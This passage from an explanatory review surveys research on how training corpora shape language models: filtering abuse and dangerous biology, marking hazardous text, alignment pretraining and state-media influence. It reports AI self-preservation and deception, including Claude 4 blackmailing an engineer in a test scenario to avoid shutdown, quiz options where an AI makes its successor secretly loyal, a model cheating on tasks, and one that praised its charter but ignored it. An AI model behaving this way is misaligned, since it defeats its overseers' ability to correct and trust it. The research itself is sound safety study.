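These results count against simple filtering, but they don't isolate the effect of training on text about harm. The treated text also included examples of refusals, so models trained on it were shown how to refuse as well as what to refuse. Adding the same refusals to an otherwise safe corpus would help separate the two effects. Models that started on the treated text earlier also saw more of it, although more was not always better, since models that started late sometimes did best.

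Some independent evidence suggests that this kind of text works late in pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that finished pretraining on ordinary web text with models that finished on a safety corpus. Both groups then had the same post-training. Refusals eroded less in the models that finished on the safety corpus. On one set of unsafe prompts, their measure of erosion was 35.7, compared with 51.2 for the web-text models. A single pass through the safety corpus, only 219 million tokens, gave most of the benefit.

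Other researchers would keep the facts in abusive text and discard the abuse. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini to rewrite exchanges from 4chan's politics board this way. But a rewritten corpus could lack the contrast that made Li and colleagues' models easier to correct, unless the rewriting recorded what was wrong with the original. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that in some cases it may be best to combine more good examples, explanations around the bad ones, and filters for the worst.

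### Removing dangerous biology

Dangerous knowledge raises a different problem, because the text is often accurate, polite and useful to scientists. Developers worry most about biology. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

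A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests and block some answers. It loses that control when it publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Users can then switch off any external safeguard and train the model further. Refusals added in post-training are easy to remove with further training because the knowledge is still in the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model would be safer if it had never learned the material. Their filter works in two stages:

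1. A program searches every document for terms that a language model had collected from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. About 92% of documents pass at once, which keeps the process cheap.
2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which ones contain the targeted knowledge.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For most of their training data, the team skipped the classifier and deleted everything that reached the second stage.

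The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but relatively harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the team removed the ones that models could guess. They also ran a version without the list of possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version but kept some ability on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had learned shortcuts for such tests. The team found no meaningful loss in common sense, reading or subjects outside biology.

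The filtered models' ignorance of the removed subject held up fairly well through further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, over ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid the post-training safeguards but taught the filtered models nothing about the subject.

An improvement of more than tenfold is still small here. The team concedes that the extra training is cheap for anyone equipped to do it, but argues that good training text is harder to get. The research collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble than this substitute, but nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

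Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it is given later. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant scientific abstract, it answered questions about the abstract well. A post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of the subject prevented this, and combining the method with filtering gave better protection than either alone. No combination stopped someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

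The team also tried teaching the model false biology by adding documents with deliberate errors. This didn't improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised test scores. The team suspects that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Removing words instead of pages

Deleting a whole document because of one problematic paragraph wastes the rest. An article about hydroponic farming, for example, may mention *E. coli* once and otherwise discuss water and lettuce. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show any dangerous skills. They wanted to make the models bad at medicine but keep them good at everything else, including the rest of biology.

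A small classifier scored every token in context, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. The researchers then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. They either left the tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank placeholder.

Both methods worked better than deleting documents, because the models lost less ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability. On two medical exams, the largest models trained without medical tokens scored about what guessing would give. When asked about health, they produced sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse on biology but no worse on other subjects.

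Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford measured this by estimating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. To match their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about one thirtieth as much computing after document filtering and less than one 7,000th as much after token removal.

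The larger figure, a factor of 7,000, is rough because it extends the trend well below the smallest model in the main series. Developers who train efficiently increase the text in proportion to the parameters, so computing grows with the square of a model's size. The smallest model had 61 million parameters and the largest had 1.8 billion, so the smallest used about (61 ÷ 1,800)², or one 870th, of the computing. It is clearer that the gap widens with size, because unfiltered models get better at medicine as they grow and filtered ones improve much more slowly.

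It may not keep widening. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through, or work it out from related subjects. Rathi and Radford raise the first possibility, and they tested only models far smaller than the current leading ones.

The classifier also has to be accurate. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, and a large model can then relearn much of the harmless material from the remaining text. But the heaviest filters reduced performance in every subject.

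After some training in refusal, the model trained with medical tokens removed declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests. This was unexpected, because a model that has never learned medicine might seem less able to recognise medical questions and decline them. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

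### Leaving viruses out of a protein model

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of text. It predicts missing amino acids much as an ordinary language model predicts words. Scientists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights. The developers of at least two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left viral data out of the training set as a precaution.

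Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how much protection filtering gives by training their own models, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained some on every kind of protein in a public database and others on the same data without viral proteins.

The filter selectively weakened predictions for viral proteins, and as with Rathi and Radford's language models, its effect grew with model size. For viral proteins, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 when viruses were removed from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter. The models evidently had to be trained on viral proteins to become good at predicting the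 effects of mutations in them, but not in other proteins.

In models with 650 million parameters, a narrow filter had more than 60% of the effect of a broad one while removing about a fortieth as much data. Removing the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, raised the penalty on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, raised it by 0.161.

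But further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability, and this took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues' argument about scarce data doesn't apply here because most protein sequences are public. Recovery cost more for larger models, so the expense might become a real obstacle at much greater sizes. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their tests measure skill at predicting viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how that skill translates into an ability to cause harm.

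### Facts and conduct

Removing dangerous knowledge from a corpus can make a model safer, while removing abusive text can make it harder to manage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because knowledge differs from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in some way. Scientific facts are precise and appear in a small part of the corpus, so a model that hasn't read them can't easily reconstruct them. Abuse needs no special knowledge, so a model that knows the words "your", "family" and "disgusting" can combine them into an insult it has never read. A model that has read very little abuse can still produce some but may be worse at recognising it.

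Declining to be abusive therefore requires an ability that declining to explain a laboratory method doesn't. Rathi and Radford add that a model trained without medical text can use unfamiliarity as a signal to refuse. It only has to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Unfamiliarity doesn't work as a signal for abuse, which consists largely of ordinary words arranged in a hostile way.

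Their theory predicts that a model relying on unfamiliarity should recognise medicine as a whole but struggle with distinctions inside it. The filtered models were almost as good as unfiltered ones at telling medical text from other text, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to answer some and refuse others.

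The hypothesis fits most of the evidence, but it rests on a loose comparison. Li and colleagues, Sam and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues used different corpora, model sizes and tests. The researchers studying abuse measured how models behaved, often after some correction, while *Deep Ignorance* mostly measured what base models knew. Filtering abuse also does part of what developers want, since the model trained only on C4 was the less abusive of the two before anyone corrected them. In a better test, researchers would filter abuse from one copy of a corpus and biology from another, then put the resulting models through the same post-training and attacks. O'Brien and colleagues took a small step in this direction by testing models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, and found that those trained on text filtered for harmful content weren't consistently harder to retrain than those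 trained on unfiltered text.

Filtering out dangerous scientific knowledge does not always work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter on the training data of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective. Removing a whole field seems to work better than removing a niche topic within it, perhaps because a model can infer much of the topic from the rest of the field. The review does not establish exactly why particular filters fail, partly because companies rarely disclose how much text they removed. It also leaves open whether filtering can work in cybersecurity, where defending a system often requires the same knowledge as attacking it.

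### What filtering costs legitimate science

The finding that broad filters work best is a problem for scientists, who would lose the most from them. Vaccine researchers, for example, need to know how viruses spread and mutate. In *Deep Ignorance*, a filter that used only a word search removed 9.4% of the documents from the final phase of training. Adding a classifier cut this to 5.0%, which means the classifier rated almost half of the documents caught by the word search as harmless. Removing tokens instead of whole documents loses even less harmless text, but when Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine this way, their models still lost a little knowledge of biology.

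Deleting text may also harm models more as they grow and good text runs short. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies training with limited data and finds that "no filter can be the best filter". A loss too small for current tests to detect could matter more in a model that has already trained on all the other available text.

One way to limit the harm is to give different people different models. Rathi and Radford propose a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted users. A developer could make the complete model by teaching the filtered one the missing subject, which takes much less computing than training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a single filtered model and connecting it to a specialist library when a trusted scientist uses it. A filtered model can still use whatever it reads later, which is the main weakness of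 filtering but an advantage here. Both approaches require someone to decide who counts as trusted, and a student or a researcher at a little-known institute may find it harder to qualify than a professor at a famous one.

### Marking dangerous text

Another option is to leave the dangerous text in the corpus and label it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) took models that had already been through post-training and continued their pretraining on biology papers. A program gave each sentence a hazard score and placed a special marker before the ones that scored highly, about 40% of the total. The researchers then trained the models to answer dangerous questions when the marker was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. Users never get the marker, so the models refuse when they ask such questions, and still refuse if they type the marker into a question themselves.

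The reason for training a model to answer the questions it is supposed to refuse is that a model taught only to refuse will learn a crude rule, such as declining anything that mentions a virus, while one also trained to answer can base its refusal on what the answer would contain. The table shows results for a model with 14 billion parameters on open-ended questions. "Unlearning" here means altering the model's parameters to suppress its knowledge of the subject. The last column gives the share of responses to dangerous questions that contained usable detail.

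| Method | Dangerous questions refused | Ordinary virology questions refused | Ordinary virology questions answered correctly | Usable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0% | 34.3% | 45.0% |
| Refusal training only | 94.7% | 48.2% | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| Unlearning | 0.4% | 0% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Marking | 87.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% | 6.9% |

Marking gives the best balance, but the model still refused nearly a third of ordinary virology questions and revealed more usable detail than it did with refusal training alone. After unlearning, the model never refuses ordinary questions, but its answers to dangerous ones, though they contain errors, can still include real procedures.

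Lee and colleagues also tested whether knowledge makes refusals more precise by varying the share of correct answers in the marked training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more of the dangerous knowledge were better at refusing only dangerous questions, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's results, because a model can refuse all questions on a subject it was not trained on, but it needs to know the subject to distinguish the dangerous questions from the harmless ones.

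Simpler labels have had mixed results for abusive text. Li and colleagues began each training document with a sentence labelling it as toxic or non-toxic. When asked for non-toxic text, the model scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for an uncorrected model trained on the same corpus without labels. On RealToxicityPrompts it scored 30.1, hardly better than the unlabelled model's 31.2.

Marking dangerous knowledge protects the public only while the developer keeps control of the model, because anyone who has the weights also has the knowledge. Lee and colleagues say that an open-weight release would need further defences. The case for leaving dangerous text out is therefore much stronger for a company that publishes its weights than for one that serves its model from its own computers, which can use a more inclusive corpus.

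## Does what the corpus says about AI and politics change how a model behaves?

A corpus without abuse or dangerous biology would still be full of opinions and would include decades of writing about AI, much of it about machines that lie to people and take over. If training on insults teaches a model to insult, training on novels about such machines might teach it to act like them, and training on one party's newspapers might make it favour that party.

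In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, the DeepMind researcher Alex Turner set out the worry that writing about misaligned AI could help to produce it. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users don't want, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. If most stories in a corpus about an AI facing shutdown end in rebellion, a base model will tend to continue a prompt about its own shutdown in the same way.

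Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small demonstration of the mechanism. A model trained on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin" answered in German when a prompt identified it as Latent's AI. In a real case, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, the model sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from research transcripts the company had published, and Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. But Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical".

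### Fifteen million documents about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on different corpora of about 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most writing about AI. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's corpus and well in the other's.

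Language models wrote these documents in forms such as research papers, news articles and film summaries. Each describes an AI facing a high-stakes decision and explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

The team then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, based on the scenario AI 2027, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad option always offers something that would help with almost any aim, such as survival or more resources. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad option (50% if it guesses at random), averaged over eight variations in wording and order.

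| Writing about AI in the corpus | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still picked the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Post-training narrowed the gap between these two models but did not close it. The model trained on bad examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, much as the models trained on some 4chan text became easier to correct.

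The timing of the good examples made little difference in one comparison. Models that got them throughout training scored 13.2% after post-training, and models that got a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of training, scored 15.2%. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating all of pretraining.

These effects are large, but the test makes the method look better than it is. The team wrote about 2,800 good documents for each of the 2,671 questions in the first column, so the training in effect prepared the model for those questions. The second column is a fairer test because the team drew its questions from a textbook and wrote no documents for them. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and a model could score well on both by learning to pick whichever option sounds more responsible. Picking that option in a quiz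 also doesn't show that a model would behave responsibly over a long task with real tools, which these models were too weak to attempt.

The evidence that pessimistic writing does harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Extra bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. Removing writing about AI lowered the scores, but the blocklist caught 9.3% of the pretraining text, including neutral discussion of AI, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing pessimistic writing.

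Tice and colleagues describe the loss in capability as minimal. Average scores over seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the good examples were used throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Scores on some tests fell further. On PIQA, a test about practical tasks, the score fell from 66% to 55%, not far above guessing. The team trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

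### What later training does to the effect

Post-training at the leading companies involves much more than Tice and colleagues could afford, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 test that included reinforcement learning. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, leaving a third unchanged. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

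On the original questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic tests, the effect mostly disappeared. In conversations, the two models trained on documents about AI did about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. As agents, all three did about the same on average. OpenAI speculates that reading about misalignment, in either direction, may help a model learn from later training. The experiment left out safety training and used a small part of the document collection, so a fuller version might do better.

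Anthropic got more encouraging results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats and hadn't covered a model acting on its own. Without that training, they think, the model fell back on the behavior its pretraining text made likely for an AI in a dramatic story. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a similar scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

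They then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. In a separate run, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

The same work also found that post-training on only 3 million tokens of well-chosen chats, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, cut the average rate of misbehaviour over three scenarios to about 1%. The experiments started from different models, so the two results can't be compared directly.

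OpenAI and Anthropic may have reached different results because Anthropic's documents described the character its model would later play, while OpenAI's described AI systems in general. Anthropic also gave its model safety training after training it on the documents. Nobody has tested which difference matters.

In September 2026, Baines, Bostock and colleagues published an experiment that suggests when the corpus has most influence. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, they invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers that minimise cost. They then gave both groups 8,192 practice examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive.

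When the two motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, to favour the cheaper crew over the fair one. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

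The team also tested whether documents can teach rules that the practice examples leave out. For two such rules, the charter documents raised the largest model's compliance from 19% to 53%, which is an improvement but would be a poor safeguard. Another charter model, trained with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still picked the cheaper crew.

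The setting is artificial, and most results come from a single run. A made-up charter also has much less support in the rest of the corpus than a value like honesty. But the results fit Anthropic's explanation quite well. What a model has read about AI seems to matter most in situations that later training didn't cover, and even a little contrary training can override it.

### Should developers remove pessimistic writing about AI?

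Some people want laboratories to filter out most AI safety research, hostile-robot fiction and critical news coverage. Transformer points out that this would exclude its own article. Filtering would cost little compared with pretraining, and supporters argue that post-training can't be trusted to remove what a model learned earlier. An earlier summary of *Alignment Pretraining* gives them some support. When the team trained its finished models further on harmless material, the models drifted back towards their behaviour before post-training. Those pretrained on good examples got better, and those pretrained on bad examples got worse.

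The researchers who ran that experiment nevertheless don't expect to recommend filtering. A model that had read almost nothing about AI risk would be less useful to safety researchers, and would give worse advice to officials and members of the public who asked about the dangers. Filtering also seems unnecessary if one adds good examples, since adding them alone worked about as well as doing both.

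Others doubt there is much of a problem. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before these experiments, argues that post-training matters far more than pretraining. Its example is Claude, which mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be and hardly at all like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share its makers' interest in animal rights, which is not an interest of most people writing on the internet. The essay also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which documents about Claude cheating on tasks made it cheat more, until fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect.

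The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027, one of the gloomiest and best-known scenarios, so it has an interest in this conclusion. OpenAI's result supports the conclusion, while Anthropic's blackmail research suggests that pretraining can still matter in situations nobody thought to train for. The essay's other argument holds either way. If pessimistic writing does turn out to be harmful, a handful of companies can filter it out of their training data, which is much easier than persuading every novelist and researcher to stop publishing it.

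The case for a narrower filter is better. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, told Transformer that developers should remove discussions of the security measures they use against misbehaving models. A model that had to work out for itself how to evade those measures would be more likely to make a mistake and get caught. Like the argument for removing dangerous biology, this one is about knowledge and doesn't depend on whether stories shape a model's character. It also has a similar drawback, because researchers who want a model's help in designing such measures would need one with that knowledge.

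### Do models pick up a corpus's politics?

Several studies have found that language models tend to give left-leaning answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, checked whether their training data leans the same way. They sampled English documents from the data behind three open models and had two language models classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. These are some of the results:

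| Data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining of OLMo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining of Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (pretraining of Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (post-training of OLMo 3) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data (post-training of OLMo 3) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

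More than 90% of the documents in each collection were neutral. The classifiers were more likely to miss left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

The team then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they scored a corpus as

stance = (documents in favour − documents against) ÷ (documents in favour + documents against)

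If 300 documents support stricter migration rules and 100 oppose them, the data's stance is (300 − 100) ÷ 400, or 0.5. Researchers scored the models on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement with varied wording. The models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in the data, where 1 would be a perfect match. OLMo 3 already matched its data closely before post-training.

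This evidence is weaker than it looks because the pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon's opinions would therefore match OLMo's corpus almost as well as its own, and a comparison over eight issues can't show that either model got its views from the text it trained on. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't established a cause. To do that, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on corpora with different political views.

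It is also unclear what a developer should do about the imbalance. The study counts documents that favour environmental protection as left-leaning, and a corpus could contain many of them because its writers are partisan or because they are describing a real problem. A developer could aim for equal numbers of left and right documents, but the boundary between left and right differs between countries, and there are some views that most people would not want to balance. Ceron and colleagues give defences of Nazism as an example. They ask developers to document what a corpus contains so that others can trace its effects, but they don't call for equal numbers.

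### State media in the corpus

The evidence for a causal effect is better for state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or distributed through an official app. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, and found them in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

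Next, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on different kinds of Chinese text. The original model had been trained on little Chinese. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original's. For example, the original answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the retrained model answered no and referred to a "people's democracy". Training on other state-controlled news or random Chinese web pages shifted the answers in the same direction, but less, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general and part from the scripting.

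Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. They gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* mentions Turkmenistan and Vietnam as examples of such countries. The 37-country result is only a correlation, and people in those countries may write differently about politics for other reasons. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but think state control of the media best explains all six.

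This complicates the case for multilingual corpora. A developer who adds text in a language to include its speakers may mostly be adding their government's views, especially on political subjects, because censorship has suppressed much of what the speakers would otherwise have written. Blocking official websites wouldn't solve the problem, because only 12% of the matching Chinese documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies that had spread elsewhere.

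Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional, but Russia appears to have tried to exert it deliberately. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, a group of sites called the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to attract readers. The paper cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses. But chatbots can search the web, so they may have found some of those stories while answering rather than learned them in training.

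TildeOpen's makers responded by excluding the network and other sites under EU sanctions. They also filtered out Russian-language text on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses competing views on them and the remaining text doesn't reflect what people there freely think. This argument is reasonable, but it means a European developer decides which Russian political writing counts as authentic. The filter will probably remove some sincere opinions along with the propaganda.

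Propagandists don't need their own websites to get text into training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that text planted in public comment sections could reach about 0.13% of the documents in a typical web corpus, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. In small models, such text shifted preferences between rival companies. Ordinary post-training weakened the shift, especially in the larger of these models, which kept less than 15% of it. All of them were tiny by current standards, so it is hard to say how much of the shift would remain in a leading model.

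### Adding text, removing text and who decides

Adding good examples to a corpus interferes less with what a model knows than deleting bad ones, because everything people wrote is still there. A model can still explain the argument for worrying about AI if its corpus contains that argument.

The difference between deleting documents and adding them is smaller for a model's default answers, which depend on proportions. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents on whether AI will turn against people, of which 80 say yes and 20 say no. A developer who wants an even split can delete 60 that say yes, leaving 20 on each side, or add 60 that say no, making 80 on each side. Both cut the pessimists' share from 80% to 50%, so someone who objects to losing influence over future models has almost as much reason to object to the additions as to the deletions.

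Invented documents also raise a question of honesty, since some of them look like news reports of events that never happened. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* includes the defence that documents about a well-behaved AI become true if training on them produces one. But the training can fail, as it did with the charter model, which praised the charter and then ignored it. Documents of this kind would have given that model a false description of itself. Clearly labelled fiction, which Anthropic used for its stories, avoids much of this difficulty and needn't be expensive to produce. One grant of $5,000 went to a plan for about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well. At 100,000 tokens each, they would come to 500 million tokens, as many as Tice and colleagues used in their late-training experiments.

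The same technique can promote almost any value. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses it to teach models compassion for animals, which many people would welcome but some livestock farmers might not. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends drawing on ethical traditions from many cultures, so that a model doesn't end up with "the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco". Someone would still have to choose the traditions and how much of each to include. Tice and colleagues leave the choice of values to others and acknowledge that people with bad intentions could also use the method.

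Very few users want an assistant that deceives them or resists being switched off, so a company that adds stories against such behaviour to its training data isn't taking sides in a real dispute. It needs a much stronger justification for adding text on migration or taxation, because its customers disagree about these subjects and most would never know it had done so. Its method would then differ little from a government's use of scripted news, except for whatever the company chose to disclose. Tice and colleagues released all of their invented documents, about 11 billion tokens, so anyone who distrusts the values in them can at least inspect them.

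## Does publishing the corpus make a model more trustworthy?

Inspecting a published corpus reveals something about a model only if the model was trained on that corpus and readers can recognise problems in it. Both conditions often hold for open-source software, and many advocates of open models expect the same benefits.

Anyone can read an open-source program's source code, so with enough independent reviewers, somebody should notice each bug. Programmers call this the "many eyes" principle. Reviewers can also rebuild the program from its source and compare the result, bit by bit, with the version the vendor distributes, so a vendor who secretly added code would risk getting caught. The principle has critics even in software. Zingg and colleagues cite bugs in open code that nobody noticed for years and a comparison of open and closed programs that found no significant difference in the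 number or severity of their security flaws.

In their October 2026 paper, they ask how much of the argument applies to language models. They distinguish three things a developer can publish: the data, the weights (the model's parameters), and the pipeline (the code and settings that turn the data into the weights).

| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| None of the three | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 3, Grok 4 |
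| Weights | Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Weights and data | Zamba2 |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) |
| Weights, data and pipeline | OLMo, Pythia, Apertus 1.5, Lucie-7B, Nemotron 3 |

They call models in the last row "fully transparent", though Nvidia withheld some of Nemotron 3's training text because it had no right to redistribute it. They know of no notable model whose developer published the training data but not the weights.

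### Where the comparison with software fails

Very few organisations could afford to retrain a published model on its published data, and any that did would almost certainly get different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the developer lied.

Flaws are also harder to repair in a language model than in ordinary software. A programmer can usually fix a security flaw by changing a few lines of code, and an app store then delivers the update. Zingg and colleagues say that quick repairs to a language model, such as further training, are unreliable and sometimes only make the flaw harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is the dependable repair, but no established system delivers the new weights to people who downloaded the old ones.

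Some of those people wouldn't want the repair. A company updates a faulty web server to protect itself, but someone using a faulty model to plan an attack would rather keep the fault, and the victims may never have used the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

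The last difference is that programmers write source code for other people to read, while weights are billions of numbers with no clear link to what the model does. People can read a corpus one page at a time, but nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from it.

The problems with repairs and with harm to outsiders come from releasing weights, so a company that published its corpus but kept its weights private would largely avoid them. The other two problems apply to the corpus itself.

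### Matching the weights to the corpus

Retraining gives different weights because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004 and rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Training involves an enormous number of such sums. Graphics chips split each sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders, so small discrepancies appear and grow.

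In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) showed that a developer can prevent this, at least for a small model. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip and draws the same random numbers everywhere. The documents also arrive in the same order however many machines are used. After each of the 80,957 training steps, the software recorded a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact state. Anyone can download the corpus, replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that the fingerprint matches.

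This made training slow. On six machines, the software processed about a fifth as many tokens per second as standard software, not counting the time spent on fingerprints. The team's other measurements imply that the real run was 6.7 times slower. Partly for this reason, they trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what the similar OLMo 2 1B received. Their model averaged 25.4% on a set of tests where OLMo scored 31.9%.

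Auditing is slow too. At the speeds the paper reports, one of the chips used for training would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to share the work. The volunteers would have to check nearly every step, because if a developer secretly added data to five steps, every later step would still replay correctly from the altered model. Volunteers who checked a random tenth of the steps would have a 41% chance of catching at least one of the five.

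Other methods have different weaknesses. In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps a record of training that others can spot-check, but researchers have found ways to defeat it. A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that the training took place as described, without revealing the data, but generating one takes far too much computation for a large model.

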